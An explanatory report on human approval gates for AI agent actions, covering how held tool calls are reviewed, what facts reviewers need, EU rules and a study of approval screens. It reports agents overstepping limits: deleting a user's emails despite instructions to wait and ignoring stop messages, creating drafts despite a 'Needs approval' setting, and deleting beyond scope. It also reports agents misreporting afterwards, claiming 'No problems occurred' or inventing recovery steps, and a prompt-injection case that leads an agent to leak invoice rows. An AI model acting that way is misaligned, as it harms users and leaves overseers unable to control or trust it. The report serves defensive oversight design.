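# Human decision requests for paused AI agent actions: context, reasons, alternatives and timeouts

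## What is a held action, and what is the reviewer asked to decide?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. It reads email, edits files, makes payments or runs commands, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Most of these steps are harmless or easy to undo. But a payment or a deletion may be harmful and hard to undo, so many developers have the software around the model hold such actions until a person decides whether to allow them.

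A held action is an action that an agent has proposed and that software, called the gate, has stopped. The reviewer is the person with authority to decide on it. The reviewer receives a decision request, which is a record of one held action with facts about it, reasons for it, the possible answers and a deadline. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of this practice in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026.

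### How the gate stops a tool call

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments in a format that a program can read. A separate program reads the call, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The application that hosts the agent asks a server for a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server a request to run it. Until the tool runs, the call has had no effect on the world, and a program that intercepts it can forward it, block it or hold it.

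OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool called cancel_order, which takes an order number. The developer has marked the tool as needing approval. When a user types "Cancel order 123," the model generates the matching call and the run pauses. The model can still determine that a cancellation is needed, but the tool doesn't run until a person approves the call.

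Gates differ in how they select the calls to stop. LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, offers a component that checks every tool call against the developer's policy and halts the run when a call needs review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses three kinds of standing rule, each decided in advance for a whole class of actions: deny, ask and allow. It checks them in that order and applies the first that matches, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Developers can add their own checks, which run before these rules. Anthropic notes that the deny and ask rules still apply even if one of those checks returns "allow".

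The reviewer may take a minute or a week, so the gate also has to save the run, for example as a snapshot. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that the company's software returns a list of the calls that need a decision and a saved copy of the run's state instead of a final answer. The application stores the copy, collects the decision, and hands the copy back to continue from the same point. If one agent has called another as a tool, the request still appears on the outermost run, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*.

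Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes another method, replay, for agents that write short programs to call their tools. When a program reaches a tool that needs approval, the system records the method and its arguments and stops the program. After approval, it runs the program again from the top. It reads the results of finished calls from a log instead of repeating them, then executes the approved call and continues. Without the log, a program that had sent an email before the pause would send it again.

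### The states of a request

A request starts as a proposed action, which is a tool call that the model has generated and the gate has not yet checked. Most calls never become requests, because a rule lets them run or blocks them. If a rule requires human review, the gate holds the action, saves the run, and sends the request to the reviewer.

A hold can end in four ways, and the action eventually either runs or is dropped. If the reviewer approves, the gate releases the call with the arguments the agent proposed. If the reviewer changes the request, say by correcting an amount, the altered call runs instead of the original. If the reviewer refuses, the call does not run. The agent may receive the refusal with a comment and propose something else, which counts as a new action. If nobody answers before the response deadline, the request expires and a preset timeout rule determines what happens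 next.

A log that merges some of these states loses information. Approval only releases a call, and the tool may still fail, so a record that ends at "approved" doesn't show whether the payment left the account. Refusal and expiry can both end with a dropped action, but only a refusal means that somebody judged it. Cloudflare's sample code includes a timeout example that reports an error and mentions escalation to a manager, but its sample audit table accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions, so a developer who copied it would have nowhere to enter an expiry.

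Some calls also proceed without a new request to the reviewer. OpenAI documents that its software first looks for a stored decision and asks only if it finds none. A decision normally applies to a single call, but the application can extend it to every later call of the same tool in that run.

### What "bounded" means

A bounded decision request covers one action, shows selected facts about it, offers a fixed set of answers, and has a deadline. Together, these limits replace open-ended supervision of an agent with a question that a person can finish answering.

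Products observe these limits unevenly. According to its reference pages, LangChain's component puts several calls that need approval into a single request, so a reviewer may face a deletion alongside three routine file edits. OpenAI's requests contain few facts; the documented ones are the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. LangChain limits the reviewer to four answers: approve, edit, reject and respond (the last is for tools whose purpose is to ask the user something). Deadlines vary most. Cloudflare's expense example waits seven days, whereas LangChain advertises in *Human-in-the-loop* that a run can be paused indefinitely.

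The terminology in this area, including "bounded decision request", is not settled. Wang and colleagues use the term "runtime approval", Yan uses "runtime permission prompts", and OpenAI's software returns "interruptions". In CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for building agents, a ticket-booking agent asks its user for "confirmation". The formats differ as much as the names. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, written for a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, starts from the complaint that agent frameworks have no standardized way to handle such pauses.

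### Three questions behind one button

Suppose a shop employee has to approve the order cancellation from the earlier example. He has to decide three things. The first is whether the customer wanted to cancel, since she may have mistyped the order number or only asked whether she still could. The second is whether the cancellation is allowed, since the shop may let its support agent cancel only small orders. The third is whether it is wise now, since the parcel may have left the warehouse an hour ago. If he presses "approve", he says yes to all three, even if he didn't consider them all.

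Only the user fully knows what they wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable model would still face this problem, because part of the relevant context never reaches the model. Their example is an agent that proposes to delete every temporary file in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how this particular user works, so no list of forbidden commands can settle it.

The user's wishes do not determine whether an action is permitted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that deals with many people who want different things. If each customer's intent determined what the agent may do, a malicious customer could use it as a proxy. Yan similarly distinguishes what a user prefers from what the assigned task authorizes, and counts an action that goes beyond anything the user asked for as overreach even if the user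 is content with it.

Whether an action is still wise depends on current conditions, which keep changing while the request waits. The saved run does not reflect those changes, so an agent paused on Monday and resumed on Thursday still uses Monday's account balance unless something makes it check the balance again.

Software can take over much of the second question by limiting what the agent can do. Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent permissions separate "What can it touch?" from "When must it ask?". Operating system limits on file and network access address "What can it touch?" and hold even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. The more forbidden actions these limits block, the more attention the reviewer can give to intent and timing, where rules written in advance are least likely to help.

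### Why the hold must sit outside the model

The easiest way to hold an agent's actions is to ask the agent to wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. By then, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

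Yue's explanation is that her instruction, which was part of the chat, was lost when the software compressed the session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a long session fills that window, the software replaces the older material with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes this step as lossy, like image compression. The same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger and triggered the compression.

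All of this comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and the news reports add no technical investigation. When asked afterwards, the agent said that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This seems to conflict with the theory that the rule was gone, but it is weak evidence because a model can generate a plausible apology whether or not it still has the rule. The case does show that a rule can work for weeks and then stop working, with no sign to the user that anything has changed.

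The agent then wrote the rule into a memory file, where it would survive later compressions. That makes forgetting less likely, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. Wang and colleagues call this self-compliance and consider it about as good as asking the agent to promise to behave. They found it widely used, for example in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session. Such rules are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model mistakes instructions in an email or on a web page for its user's. Anthropic tells Claude Code's users that what they write in a prompt shapes what the model tries to do, while the permission rules determine what the software allows. If there had been a gate between Yue's agent and the delete function, her mail would not have been deleted even if the agent had forgotten her instruction.

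The gate must sit outside the agent's model, and it must also work as labeled. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents using test accounts and folders. In the Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When questioned, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model was reviewing the actions behind the setting, and that users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft is a mild case because nobody receives it, but a model still made a decision that the user had reserved for a person.

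An approval requirement can also cover one route to an action and leave another open. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked Michael and Roesner for approval before every action that fell under a permission setting. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

### What designers have tried

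Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control what an agent may do. Twelve aim to spare the user effort, eleven express permissions in a formally grounded way, and twelve enforce permissions deterministically, so that the same call always gets the same result. No proposal fully achieves all three. Only three of the 21 have a person judge actions as they come up, whereas four of the five commercial agents do so at least some of the time. The usual alternative in commercial agents is review by another model, over which users have little control. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for ways to avoid the decision requests that companies already use. The commercial findings describe closed products at one point in time. These products change often, and Michael and Roesner could observe only their external behavior.

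Wang and colleagues see the same split. Five of the 59 papers in their survey deal with runtime approval, yet it is popular with companies, which they take as evidence that human judgment is the more reliable foundation. That conclusion seems hasty, because approval prompts are easy to build and move responsibility onto the user, which would make them popular even if reviewers caught very little. The survey also relies on public documentation, so it could miss a "Needs approval" setting that does not always trigger a prompt.

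Their breakdown of the design space holds up regardless. They sort runtime approval along six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the designer chooses | Options in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the reviewer approves | One command or call; a batch; a whole plan; a file change; a wider permission |
| Granularity | How much one approval covers | A command, a tool call, a plan, a session, or an amount that varies with risk |
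| Trigger | When the gate stops the agent | At every action; at the edge of a sandbox; at high estimated risk; on a dangerous pattern; by the user's own rule; when the agent's confidence is low |
| Response options | Which answers are possible | Allow or deny; the same with "always"; approve, edit or reject; graded levels; approve with comments |
| Fatigue mitigation | How the system cuts the number of requests | Remembered approvals; automatic approval inside a sandbox; risk screening; approval of plans or sessions; no approvals at all |
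| Information shown | What the reviewer sees | A bare question; the raw command; the command with its risk explained; a before-and-after comparison; a plan; a summary that expands |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. The table has counterparts for three of the four limits of a bounded request. It has none for the deadline, although the question of what happens if the reviewer is asleep applies to every held action.

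"Always allow" reduces interruptions, but each click permanently adds to the actions that nobody reviews. Automatic approval inside a sandbox avoids this, but it is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure of 84 percent fewer prompts in Claude Code with this approach. Risk screening, which interrupts only for dangerous actions, had the best reported results. A research system called RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 percent, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it.

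The last row of the table is closely related to the first. Reviewers get the fullest information when they approve a file change, shown with the old and new text side by side, or a plan laid out in advance. Most requests in commercial products instead concern a single command, which the reviewer typically sees on one line. A programmer may be able to judge the command from that line, but Wang and colleagues observe that it doesn't give most other people enough information.

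## Which facts does the reviewer need?

When a request shows only a command, the reviewer has to work out what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 31 of those reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect.

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Users and researchers posted 205 of them on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand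 from 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and checked its labels manually.

User review, or the lack of it, played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompts were uninformative. So better facts could have directly changed an answer in about one in nine of all the reports. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because prompts that tell people little also drive them to approve everything. That is plausible, but a collection of reports can't establish it. It can't give a failure rate either, because people rarely report a bad deletion that they caught in time.

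### A harmless-looking command

One of the 31 reports concerns the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs the script in the file setup.py. The prompt shows the command but not the script, so the reviewer approves whatever the file contains when it runs. The command looks routine because setup.py is a common name for a script that installs Python software, but it would look the same if the script deleted a folder.

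Long commands can mislead in the opposite direction. In another example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt shows a dense script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches for the result. A reviewer would learn more from seeing the one-word change than from reading the script.

Adding the contents of setup.py to the prompt would help only partly, because a script can be long and can start other programs. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that pulls in a malicious component, which reads the user's SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers) and changes the user's command-line settings. Neither effect is visible in the build command.

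A file system called YoloFS lets a command run before the user reviews it. YoloFS puts every change in a temporary store and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the result. The user sees a list of files that the command added, modified, deleted or renamed. In one demonstration, the list for a malicious script includes a new entry in the file that controls who can log in to the machine. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops reads of protected locations before they happen and asks the user about them.

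In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the task, but the changes stayed in the temporary store, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how well people read the lists. The method also covers only files, so it can't undo an email or payment that a script has sent.

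### What practitioners look at, and what they can't see

In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide on an agent's permission requests. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully and 33.6 percent said they skim them. Some reported looking for a particular detail, with 31.8 percent checking which file the request names and 25.2 percent focusing on the command or title. Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6 percent) and at unexpected requests (63.6 percent).

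Their willingness to grant a request depends on more than the type of action:

| Response | Type of request or circumstance | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | Trust in the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
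| More likely to grant | Safeguards that constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Action that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

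A command shown without context doesn't show the reviewer whether the environment is isolated or whether the action fits the task, and it may not make the action's scope clear.

Users also cannot see much of what an agent does. In the survey, 73.0 percent said that they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Interviewees were often confident only about what they could observe, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent decides when to ask for permission or what it does with their data. One approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Another could not tell what sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, were doing or which instructions they were following. A third trusted the tool but said "that doesn't mean it does what it claims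 to".

Such doubts were also common in the survey, with 62.6 percent of respondents questioning whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. Agents were rated partially or conditionally transparent by 62.6 percent, transparent by 27.1 percent and not transparent by 8.4 percent. For improvements, 57.9 percent wanted lasting records or audit logs, and 45.8 percent wanted to see what the agent had accessed.

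All of this was self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities. The figures for attention look especially unreliable because, in the same survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully.

### The action, its target and its size

Neither study changed one fact at a time to see whether reviewers' answers changed, so the argument for including each fact is based on the mistakes it could expose. An experiment with four approval interfaces addresses the separate question of whether reviewers decide better when they see more facts.

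Facts that a program can look up should come from system records, meaning the gate's own copy of the call and the logs and databases that the agent can't edit. An agent that is mistaken about an action will probably repeat the mistake when it describes the action. In 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

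The exact action and its arguments are the easiest facts to supply because the gate already has them. Showing them keeps the reviewer from approving a description that differs from the call. For a payment, the arguments include the amount, currency and receiving account, as the gate will send them. The agent can add a plain-language explanation if the request labels it as the agent's, but it should not replace the arguments.

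Exact arguments can still mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what they refer to. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems, an unquoted "~" in a command stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. To catch this, the reviewer would have needed to see the target, the object the action would actually affect. Software can translate the shorthand into a full path, or an order number into a customer's name and a list of goods, so that the reviewer can stop a correct action on the wrong object. The agent should not do the translation, because it may already have picked the wrong object.

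The target also shows whether an action stays within its expected area. Zhong and colleagues found that 42 percent of the incidents and attacks whose scope they could determine involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. The reviewer should see any outside path before approving the action, though some legitimate tasks do need outside files.

The reviewer needs to know the size of the action's effect in numbers, because an agent can propose the right kind of action at the wrong scale. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. A request to "delete generated files" would have sounded correct, but showing the number of files to be deleted next to the number the agent had created in that session would have exposed the mistake. For an email, the relevant number is the number of recipients. For a subscription, it is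 the total cost over the term as well as the first payment.

These numbers should come from a query or a trial run that changes nothing, since the agent's estimate may rest on the same misunderstanding as its command. If the software can't calculate a number, the request should list it as unknown.

### Whether anyone can undo it

Reviewers can tolerate more uncertainty about an action that is easy to reverse. Of the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31 percent were easy to recover from, 29 percent took substantial effort, and 40 percent were partly or wholly unrecoverable. The type of action alone doesn't show how hard recovery will be. Deleting a file matters little if the latest version is backed up, but may be disastrous if the only copy is on that disk.

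Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can roll an action back. For a deletion, the reviewer needs to know when the last backup was made and whether it includes the file. The label "recoverable" is not enough, because recovery could take a single click or a week of work. The agent is a poor source for this information. In 11 percent of the cases with a known reaction, agents made false claims about what had happened, and one agent invented recovery steps.

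Read-only access, which nearly all survey respondents preferred, can also cause irreversible harm. Reading a file leaves it intact, but a stolen password cannot be made secret again, and leaks of secrets accounted for 17 percent of the operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. A request to read should therefore identify the data and indicate whether it could leave the machine. Respondents seem to recognize this risk when they are told what the data is, since most would never grant access to sensitive data.

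### Who asked, and on whose authority

The reviewer needs to see the user's original instruction, because a small, reversible action on the right file can still be unwanted. Zhong and colleagues attribute 76 reports to an agent pursuing the wrong goal, including cases where an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. A reviewer who sees only "delete 12 files" can't catch this mistake. The instruction matters most when the reviewer is not the user and can't otherwise know what the user asked for.

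The wording of the user's instructions should come from the stored conversation. An agent's summary may leave out the sentence that forbids the action, because instructions can drop out of the agent's context during a long session. This happened in 28 reports, and Summer Yue believes it happened to her instruction. An accurate quotation can also mislead if the user later added an exception, so the request should show, or at least link to, the later messages that changed the task.

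Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects as well. Its access allowed all of these edits, but the instruction covered only the edits to the one project.

The reviewer also has to know whose authority the agent is using. Coding agents generally run with the user's privileges, but in a company, the person who asks for an action and the account that carries it out may be different. If a customer asks a support agent for a refund, the agent pays it with the shop's money, through an account that the customer could never use. As well as naming the agent, the request should identify the person who asked, the account that would act and any limit on what that person may authorize. The reviewer can then avoid letting someone use the shop's authority without permission. The names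 should come from login records, because anyone could write an email that leads the agent to infer it is dealing with a manager.

### Where the inputs came from

Suppose an agent proposes to pay a real invoice, for the right amount, to an account number it found in an email that morning. The payment looks the same as one to the account in the company's supplier records, but the risk of fraud is much higher. Seeing where the number came from would prompt the reviewer to check it. Prompt injection was a factor in 21 of the 290 reports, through instructions in places such as project files, GitHub issues and web pages.

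Software can trace a copied value by recording which email, page or database entry it first appeared in. Tracing an influence is harder, because a log can show that the agent read a web page before proposing a payment, but not whether the page caused the proposal. The request should show what the log supports and should not present the agent's account of its sources as a trace.

When an agent is about to send out data, the reviewer also needs to know who asked for it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, give the example of a travel tool that directs the agent to include a passport number even for a domestic flight, where it isn't needed. In their study, 205 people decided in imagined scenarios which personal data an assistant could share. Their decisions varied with the context and the data, and they often allowed too much or too little.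 A prompt like "Allow access to profile?" therefore gives the reviewer too little information. It should name the data, the recipient and the party that asked for the data.

### What is not known

No system can supply all of these facts for every action. If the request just omits the missing ones, the reviewer may assume there is nothing to worry about. For `python3 setup.py`, the request should show that the command runs a script and that the system has not determined the script's effects. The reviewer could then refuse, or ask for a run in a protected environment. The request should also flag old information, such as an account balance that nobody has checked since the agent paused.

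The agent can tell the reviewer where it guessed. It may have chosen between two customers with the same name, or assumed that "last month" meant the calendar month, and no system log marks those choices as guesses. The request can list such doubts as the agent's own, next to the agent's reason for acting. But an empty list doesn't show that the agent made no guesses. In the incidents where agents continued as if nothing was wrong, they would presumably have had no doubts to report.

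### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems can understand and control what those systems do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its official wording as of 27 July 2026, requires these systems to allow effective human oversight while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables people to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate".

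Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

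Article 14 does not list the facts a decision request should contain, and it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest rule to an approval requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. An organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

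The general duties still affect which facts the reviewer needs. A reviewer who sees a script's name but not its effect can hardly interpret the proposal correctly, and nobody can reverse an action without knowing what it changed. The article's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override. A gate outside the model fits that description better than an instruction in a chat.

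Most coding assistants would probably fall outside these rules, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers purposes listed in Annex III of the law, in eight sensitive areas that include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An agent that decides who receives public benefits is an example of the first route, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

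Adding a human reviewer doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". An agent that screens job applications therefore remains high-risk even if a person approves every rejection.

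None of these duties applies yet. An amending law signed on 8 July 2026 set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the law as in force. The amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give these dates.

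## Does more context lead to better decisions?

A request that included every useful fact would be long, and the reviewer could miss the one that mattered. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens to test whether reviewers decide better when they see more. Three showed progressively more facts. The fourth, their own design called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranged the same facts around the consequence of the action.

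### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

In their example, an agent is reconciling a company's invoices from suppliers. Its user wants an outside auditor to receive the results, but "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions that lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the reviewer approves, the auditor receives the rows that the user wanted to hold back.

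Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A reviewer can recognize it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the files it depends on. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the call and its arguments. Highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer catch that transfer, but not the problem with report.csv, because the recipient there is the right one.

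A full log of the agent's steps contains the missing fact. In the invoice example, one entry records that the agent selected raw rows. But a log lists events in the order they happened, so the reviewer has to find that entry and work out that it concerns the attachment. Some workflows in the experiment had 12 steps.

### How the ledger builds its statement

The ledger follows four design principles:

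1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's records, and check again if the arguments change after the review.
3. Describe in one statement what the action would do, given what has already happened.
4. Link each part of that statement to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

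For the invoice request, the statement directly above the decision buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the proposed email would transfer the file to the approved auditor. It doesn't call the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with "summary totals only" at the top of the screen.

The statement comes from a monitor that never reads the agent's account of its own work. A recorder captures each call the agent issues, with its actual arguments, the resources involved and the effects. The monitor uses these events to build a graph of which files derive from which others, where copies went, and who gained access. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor records every input, along with that input's own recorded ancestry, as an ancestor of the file, even if none of the input's text ended up there. This produces some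 ancestors that don't matter, but it keeps a sensitive source in the record when the agent copies it into a file with a new name.

Before a consequential action, the monitor combines the pending call with the file's ancestry and checks the result against the user's policy. The verdict is "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". The reviewer doesn't see the verdict.

Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals also derives from the raw rows the agent adds up. The record must therefore show both that the agent used the rows and what it did with them. In the example, the log entry about selecting rows shows what it did.

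Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately from the reviewers, on scripted cases. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the ancestry links and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Comparing actions with the user's restriction was just as important. Without that comparison, the monitor detected 30 violations, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 legitimate cases. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

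### The four screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice trials, each volunteer decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. Another screen added the exact arguments. The chronological log added the user's original authorization and a complete list of events. The ledger presented the same information as the log but arranged it differently, so a difference in results between the two would show the effect of arrangement alone.

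The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of unsafe requests that reviewers approved. A screen could lower this rate by making reviewers refuse everything, so Hossain and colleagues also reported the legitimate approval rate, the share of legitimate requests that reviewers approved. They measured workload with a standard questionnaire, on which higher scores mean more effort.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time per decision | Workload |
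|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. The first drop is unsurprising because two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations, and neither the conventional prompt nor the version with arguments showed the history or the user's restriction that made these requests unsafe.

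The benefit of rearranging the facts is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues found that the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points below the log's, after adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between individual people and scenarios. The 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95 percent probability under their statistical model, ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the ledger prevents more unsafe approvals than a log with the same facts. The adjusted difference in legitimate approvals was 1.7 points in the log's favor, and its interval also included zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

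The median decision was about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Workload was nearly the same for the two screens, and both required far more effort than the conventional prompt. The ledger seems to remove some of the work of connecting events, but the reviewer still has to read the evidence.

Reviewers also made mistakes when they could see all the facts. Ledger users approved 7 of 40 local violations, which were visible in the call itself, while log users approved 10. Of 80 cumulative violations, ledger users approved 22 and log users 29. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30, so the ledger showed no advantage where a summary might seem most useful. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey such a chain, but the numbers are too small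 to confirm this.

Another reason for caution is that half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the people reviewing them good reason to stay suspicious. A reviewer at work may see one unsafe request in hundreds and pay less attention to each request.

### Better judgment or more refusals?

The table shows that approvals of both unsafe and legitimate requests fell. Reviewers with more context may have become better at telling the two apart, or they may only have become more cautious. Signal detection theory separates these explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the oversight of AI.

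Signal detection theory treats a reviewer as a detector of problems. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a legitimate one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of request apart. A reviewer who refuses both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before refusing. A lower c means the reviewer refuses more readily.

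Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. With the conventional prompt, reviewers refused 45.0 percent of unsafe requests and 8.3 percent of legitimate ones. Their Z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so d′ is about 1.26 and c is about 0.75.

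Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or c. The values below are a separate calculation from their published totals, with all 20 reviewers of each screen pooled:

| Screen | Unsafe requests refused (H) | Legitimate requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
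| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Both explanations seem to be partly right, because d′ rises while c falls. By the same formulas, reviewers who refused as many legitimate requests as the ledger group, but were no better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones than the group with the conventional prompt, would approve about 43 percent of unsafe requests. Greater readiness to refuse would therefore account for roughly two fifths of the drop from 55.0 to 24.2 percent, and better discrimination for the rest.

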